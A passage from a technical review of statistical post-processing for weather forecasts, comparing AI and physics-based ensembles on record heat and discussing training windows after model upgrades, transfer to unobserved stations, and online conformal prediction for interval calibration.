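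Zhang and colleagues also have evidence that does not depend on selecting cases by outcome. HRES was still better than GraphCast in the few cases where both had forecast a record. HRES also had a better trade-off between misses and false alarms, but the main comparison used different reference data for each type of model, so the two types were not forecasting the same set of records.

The choice of reference data can change how models rank, partly because each AI model reproduces some features of its training data. In 2022, ERA5 contained about 623,000 cases of record heat and ECMWF's operational analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both. Against ERA5, the AI ensembles in the October study lost most of their advantage, and the raw IFS had a better Brier score for records at some lead times, including three days. In 2020, by contrast, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly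 beat the IFS when ERA5 was the reference but was the worst model against the operational analysis.

Measurements from 5,778 weather stations provide a more independent test, although both gridded datasets also use station data. Against these measurements, FGN's Brier score for records was 10% better than the raw IFS's at three days and 19% better at three and a half days. GenCast's was 7% and 16% better. Even so, about half of the station records exceeded the forecasts of every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the IFS.

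The direct disagreement is therefore about whether AI ensembles share the weakness of the deterministic models. The October results suggest that they do not for heat up to five days ahead. FGN forecast nearly the right number of records, and its conditional PIT values were close to uniform. Cold, wind and rain remain untested, and one year of data contains few independent heatwaves. Zhang's co-author Sebastian Engelke calls physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026), but a test of deterministic AI models cannot support such a broad claim.

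Neither study corrected the AI forecasts before scoring them against the physics models. Part of the AI ensembles' lead comes from having learned the biases of the reference data, and post-processing can also adjust a physics ensemble to those biases. When Wessel, Spuler and colleagues used ERA5 both to fit EMOS and as the reference for scoring, the corrected IFS had a better overall CRPS than both AI ensembles. Correcting both kinds of ensemble against station measurements before comparing them would show more clearly which contains more information about record-breaking weather.

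## New places, new model versions and a changing climate

An aggregator learns the errors that one forecasting system made at certain places over a certain period. When the system, the place or the climate changes, its corrections may no longer fit.

Suppose a system's forecasts for a station are 1 °C too warm on average, so its post-processing subtracts 1 °C. If an upgrade removes the warm bias and the post-processing stays the same, the corrected forecasts become 1 °C too cold. If the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, the 90% intervals then contain only 83% of the observations, and nearly all the missed observations are warmer than the interval. An upgrade can also make the corrected forecasts too wide, if EMOS has learned to widen the ensemble and the new version already has enough spread.

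### How much of the past to use

One way to handle model upgrades is to use a sliding training window, refitting the correction every day on only the latest few weeks of data. A long archive gives steadier estimates, but for years after an upgrade it consists mostly of forecasts from the old version. A weather centre can also run the new version on past dates and supply these reforecasts as training data.

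The table shows how much each approach would subtract, on average, after the upgrade in the example. The archive and the reforecasts each cover three years. The last row gives the typical random error of the estimate, assuming errors on different days are independent.

| Days since the upgrade | 40-day window (°C) | Three-year archive (°C) | Reforecasts (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
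| 20 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 365 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Random error | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The short window recovers from the upgrade within 40 days but has five times the random error. If the upgrade shifted the bias by less than about 0.23 °C, an archive from the old version would give a better correction than 40 days of data from the new one. Real errors also persist from day to day, which makes short windows even noisier.

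Training windows of 20 to 40 days are the most common in the literature, according to *Vine copula based post-processing of ensemble forecasts for temperature* (2018). Some tasks need much longer windows. When Kocsis and Baran tried 30 days for wind speed, their models became unstable at lead times beyond ten days. For rain, Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2019) found in *Isotonic Distributional Regression* that about 720 days was close to optimal for EMOS and Bayesian model averaging, because a shorter record contains too few wet days. Using only data from the same season did not make up for the smaller sample.

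The choice of training period also depends on the number of coefficients. For temperature, Lakatos chose 30 days for an EMOS model with the same coefficients at every station, 450 days for one with separate coefficients at each station, and all nine available years for neural networks. Baran and Mihalina retrained one of their networks every day on the last 40 days. Its coverage was almost exactly on target, but its CRPS was 6% worse and its intervals 19% wider than those of a network trained once on the previous year. The network retrained daily was also smaller, so the training window may not explain the whole difference.

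Frequent retraining, such as the daily refitting in probabilistic bias correction, does not solve the problem if most of the training data are still old. In the example, a correction refitted to the archive every day would still subtract 0.96 °C after 40 days. Long lead times add a delay, because a ten-day forecast can't be scored until ten days after it is issued. *Training on the Future* (2026), which covers time series in general, found that models should adapt more slowly when outcomes take longer to arrive. It also found that a network's initial training affected its errors more than any method of adaptation did.

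### What happened after real upgrades

Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Remember the past*, compared training windows using a real model upgrade. In March 2016, ECMWF changed the horizontal resolution of its ensemble, which altered the height of the ground in the model and so probably its temperature bias. Lang and colleagues applied EMOS to temperature forecasts up to three days ahead for 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. One version trained on the last 40 days, and a second added the 81 days around the same date in earlier years. A third used four years of data to fit coefficients that vary smoothly through the year, and did not refit them during the test.

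In the median over all tests, the two versions with several years of data had a CRPS about 3 to 5% better than the 40-day window. At stations in the plains and foothills, they kept this advantage even in the two years just after the upgrade, although the third version was trained only on forecasts from the old model. At Alpine stations, where a change in ground height matters most, the advantage disappeared in that period. It returned in a later test, when the training data included both model versions.

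Lang and colleagues conclude that steadier coefficients usually matter more than quick adaptation. In Innsbruck and Hamburg, the coefficients fitted to 40 days of data jumped from week to week, and those for Hamburg showed no clear seasonal pattern. But they tested only one model upgrade, at 15 stations, and note that other upgrades could give a different result.

A forecaster can also keep the old data and add an input that identifies which version each forecast came from. The simplest such input is 0 before the upgrade and 1 after it. In the example, its coefficient would become +1 °C, cancelling the old correction, while everything else the model had learned would stay in place. The coefficient has to be estimated from forecasts made after the upgrade, so this doesn't help on the first day.

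*Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts* (Primo et al., 2024) used such inputs at the German weather service. The service introduced a new method for estimating the starting state in March 2017 and replaced its regional model in February 2021. A DRN trained on data from 2010 to 2019 was slightly better at forecasting gusts above 25 knots (13 m/s) in 2020 than one trained only on data since March 2017. Adding data from the old regional model also helped slightly in 2022–23. Simple EMOS, however, did better in preliminary tests when trained only on data since the last upgrade, probably because a few linear coefficients cannot represent two model versions as well as a network can. Adding the latest gust measurements as inputs improved forecasts for the first few hours more than a longer archive did.

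Some networks have stayed competitive without retraining. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) compares eight post-processing methods for German wind gusts, all trained on data from 2010 to 2015 and kept unchanged until June 2023, through three major upgrades to the weather model. The test maintains a set of methods that may still be the best, with at most a 10% chance of ever wrongly excluding the best one. When results were averaged over 166 stations, the DRN and the Bernstein network stayed in the set throughout, and the raw ensemble was the first method excluded.

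Results at individual stations were less stable. At 55 stations, some methods that had dropped out of the set returned towards the end of the period, and the set generally grew after the 2021 upgrade. The DRN dropped out at some stations in the final year. These results concern only the ranking, so all the methods could have become less well calibrated without their order changing.

### Reforecasts and their cost

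With reforecasts, a centre doesn't have to choose between training on forecasts from old model versions and training on only a few forecasts. Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts*, call them the ideal solution because every training case comes from the current version. They also let a centre fit the new correction before an upgrade takes effect. But they need a lot of computing, which a centre could otherwise use for a finer grid or more members. Vannitsem and colleagues note that for rare events, a long archive spanning several versions may be more useful than a shorter set of reforecasts.

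AI ensembles can produce reforecasts with little computation, but the forecasting network has already trained on much of the past, so its errors on those dates may be smaller than its errors on new ones. A correction fitted to those dates would then add too little spread. The safest dates for fitting the correction are those outside the network's training data, and there may be only a few years of them.

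Demaeyer and Vannitsem (2019), in *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing*, propose calculating how an upgrade changes the forecasts and adjusting the old correction accordingly. In a simplified model of the atmosphere, the adjusted correction almost perfectly matched one trained on the new version up to four days ahead. The method requires the upgrade to be small and needs a linearised copy of the forecast model. It has not yet been shown to work on a full weather model.

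### A warming climate

Climate change affects post-processing less directly than a model upgrade does, because a good weather forecast already includes the warming. If both the forecasts and the observations rise by 0.4 °C, a fixed correction of −1 °C is still correct.

A warming climate causes errors when a method pulls forecasts towards past averages, as regression does at long lead times. If the fitted slope is 0.5 and the station has warmed by 0.4 °C since the middle of the training period, the raw forecast rises by 0.4 °C but the corrected forecast rises by only 0.2 °C, so it is 0.2 °C too cold on average. A longer archive makes this error larger because its midpoint is further in the past. Measuring both forecasts and observations as departures from a warming trend would remove the error. It would also help some methods that handle values outside the training record poorly.

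### Places without past observations

A new wind farm or an unmonitored valley has forecasts but no record of forecast errors. Lakatos tested how well corrections learned elsewhere work in such places, using 48-hour ECMWF forecasts for Germany. The models trained on about 70% of the stations and made forecasts for the rest, 30 for temperature and 53 for wind speed.

EMOS needs a rule for choosing the coefficients for a new place. The simplest version uses the same coefficients everywhere. Another sorts stations into groups with similar recent forecasts, and a new station takes the coefficients of the group it most resembles. If each station has its own coefficients, a new station takes those of the most similar station. A neural network needs no separate rule because it calculates the correction from the new station's forecasts, position and height, as it does for any other station. The graph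 network also uses information from stations within 50 km, and the transformer compares all stations.

The table shows the results with the full set of predictors. The intervals should cover 96.1% of the observations.

| Method | Temperature CRPS, known stations (°C) | Temperature CRPS, new stations (°C) | Temperature coverage, new stations | Wind CRPS, known stations (m/s) | Wind CRPS, new stations (m/s) |
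|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.141 | 1.102 | 60.7% | 0.986 | 0.966 |
| EMOS, same coefficients everywhere | 0.894 | 0.889 | 97.3% | 0.806 | 0.769 |
| EMOS, groups of stations | 0.866 | 0.919 | 96.3% | 0.768 | 0.768 |
| EMOS, per station | 0.782 | 1.066 | 92.1% | 0.595 | 1.204 |
| DRN | 0.790 | 0.874 | 92.7% | 0.604 | 0.827 |
| Graph network | 0.769 | 0.945 | 88.8% | 0.672 | 0.786 |
| Transformer | 0.760 | 0.869 | 92.1% | 0.574 | 0.840 |

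Performance at known stations was a poor predictor of performance at new ones. Per-station EMOS lost most of its benefit for temperature, and for wind speed it was 25% worse than no correction. Its coefficients reflect the hills and buildings around one station, which a new station does not share. The transformer and the DRN were best for temperature, with no significant difference between them, but EMOS with a single set of coefficients was less than 3% worse. For wind speed, grouped EMOS had a 7% lower CRPS than the DRN and beat it on 86% of days.

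The networks were also overconfident at new stations. Their temperature intervals were 5.2 to 5.7 °C wide, compared with 7.3 to 7.5 °C for the two more general versions of EMOS, and missed roughly two to three times as many observations as they should have. One likely reason is that a network learns its forecast spread from stations whose local errors it has already learned. At a new station, the local error is unknown, so the spread should be wider. If local errors have a standard deviation of 1 °C across stations and the remaining error has a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, the combined standard deviation is 1.8 °C. The 90% intervals of a forecast that uses 1.5 °C will then cover only 83% of observations. Setting the spread using stations left out of training would reveal and correct the overconfidence.

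Linking stations improved forecasts in some places and worsened them in others. On the Feldberg, a 1,490-metre mountain in the Black Forest, the graph network did much worse than the DRN because it linked stations by distance without accounting for height. At Erfurt-Weimar, which has two known stations within 50 km, the graph network's mean absolute error was 17% lower than the DRN's.

Lakatos also combined per-station EMOS with each network in a linear pool. Using one set of weights for all stations did not always improve forecasts at new stations. Separate weights for low, medium and high stations lowered the CRPS in every case, and the pool with the transformer had a CRPS of 0.861, slightly better than the transformer alone. There were only 30 new stations for temperature, so a few unusual sites can affect the ranking.

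### Widening the interval after a miss

Where observations do arrive, a forecaster can use online conformal prediction to correct the intervals continuously. Conformal prediction sets an interval's width from past errors, without assuming any shape for the distribution. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) apply it to ensembles in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*.

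For a 90% interval, the method starts with the 5% and 95% quantiles of the ensemble, q₅ and q₉₅, and adds a padding c on both sides:

interval at time t = [q₅ − cₜ, q₉₅ + cₜ]

If c is negative, the interval becomes narrower. Once the outcome is known, τ forecast steps later, the method updates the padding:

cₜ₊τ = cₜ₊τ₋₁ + η(missₜ − α)

Here missₜ is 1 if the observation fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The allowed share of misses, α, is 0.1 for a 90% interval, and η is the step size.

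Suppose the ensemble's interval is 8 to 14 °C, the padding is 0.5 °C and η is 0.1 °C. The forecaster issues 7.5 to 14.5 °C. If the thermometer shows 15 °C, the forecast misses and the padding rises by 0.09 to 0.59 °C. If it shows 14 °C, the padding falls by 0.01 to 0.49 °C. One miss cancels nine hits, so the padding can settle only where one forecast in ten misses.

Adding up the updates over T forecasts gives the long-run guarantee:

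share of misses = α + (final c − initial c)/(ηT)

If temperatures stay within a range of width b, every observation falls inside the interval once the padding exceeds b, and the padding then shrinks. Asch and colleagues prove that the share of misses therefore differs from α by at most (b + τη)/(ηT), which approaches zero as T grows. This bound does not depend on the quality of the ensemble, so it still holds after a model upgrade or in a changing climate.

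The guarantee is weak over short periods. With a range of 60 °C, η = 0.1 °C and 1,000 forecasts, it allows coverage to miss its target by about 60 percentage points. In practice, coverage is much closer to the target because the padding normally changes by far less than 60 °C. If the padding has changed by 1 °C by the end of those forecasts, coverage is off by exactly one percentage point.

Padding also cannot remove a bias. After the upgrade in the first example, the forecasts are 1 °C too cold. The method would bring coverage back to 90% by making the interval about 20% wider, although moving the interval up by 1 °C would do the same without widening it. With η = 0.1 °C, the method would take about seven weeks to add half of the necessary padding. Larger steps would be faster but would make the width fluctuate more from day to day.

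### A test on three AI ensembles

Asch and colleagues tested the method on GenCast, AIFS ENS and NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines a physics-based core with neural networks. They used near-surface temperature and 12-hour precipitation from 2022 to 2024, with 2021 as the first calibration year. Their reference was the ERA5 reanalysis, except for NeuralGCM's precipitation, where they used satellite-based data. They corrected each grid point, variable and lead time separately.

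The tested version sets the padding at each grid point to a percentile of the past year's errors there. The update rule adjusts that percentile, so the same step size works both where the weather is steady and where it is changeable.

Most of the raw five-day ensembles covered too few observations, but NeuralGCM's precipitation intervals below the 90% level covered too many. After correction, average coverage was almost exactly 90% for the 90% intervals and close to the target at other levels. Coverage of the 90% intervals also stayed close to the target at lead times from 1 to 15 days. The gains were large for GenCast's temperatures over the Andes and India and for AIFS ENS over central Africa, and small where the raw coverage was already good.

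Asch and colleagues report that coverage came within one percentage point of the target in days and within a tenth of a point in about a month. Those figures must describe an average over many grid points, because 30 forecasts at one point cannot measure coverage that precisely.

They do not give average interval widths. Their indirect evidence that the intervals did not become needlessly wide is that the CRPS hardly changed and the spread-error ratio generally moved closer to 1. The CRPS is weak evidence because it changes little when the spread is near its best value. The small change in CRPS does suggest that the correction added little information about the weather, as expected from a method that only changes widths.

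Conformal prediction gave coverage closer to the target than EMOS did, but the comparison favoured it because it drew on a year of errors, while EMOS trained on only the last 30 days. If these were calendar days, AIFS ENS, with two forecasts a week, gave EMOS only about nine cases from which to estimate four coefficients. Asch and colleagues acknowledge that a more carefully tuned EMOS might do better.

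### Days, places and types of weather

The guarantee applies to average coverage over time. It can therefore hold when intervals are too wide on settled days and too narrow on stormy ones, a fault that a flat PIT histogram can also hide. Even the absurd method of issuing an interval that covers every possible temperature on nine days out of ten, and an empty interval on the tenth, achieves 90% coverage.

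In the test, raw coverage was lower on days when the observation exceeded the 95th percentile for that place and date. The correction helped with extreme temperatures but only marginally with extreme precipitation. Low coverage on such days does not prove that a forecast is faulty because, as in the forecaster's dilemma, selecting cases by their outcome makes even a good forecast look bad. For example, a calibrated climatological forecast has a 90% interval that ends at the 95th percentile, so the interval misses the observation on all of these days.

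Correcting the forecast intervals separately at each grid point guarantees long-run coverage at each one. If several points shared a correction, only their combined coverage would be guaranteed, and the intervals could miss far too often at one point while hardly ever missing at another. A point without observations gets no guarantee, because nobody can check whether its intervals missed.

Separate intervals also do not describe how places vary together. Asch and colleagues suggest restoring these relationships with methods such as the Schaake shuffle or ensemble copula coupling, but the resulting joint forecast would not have the intervals' guarantee.
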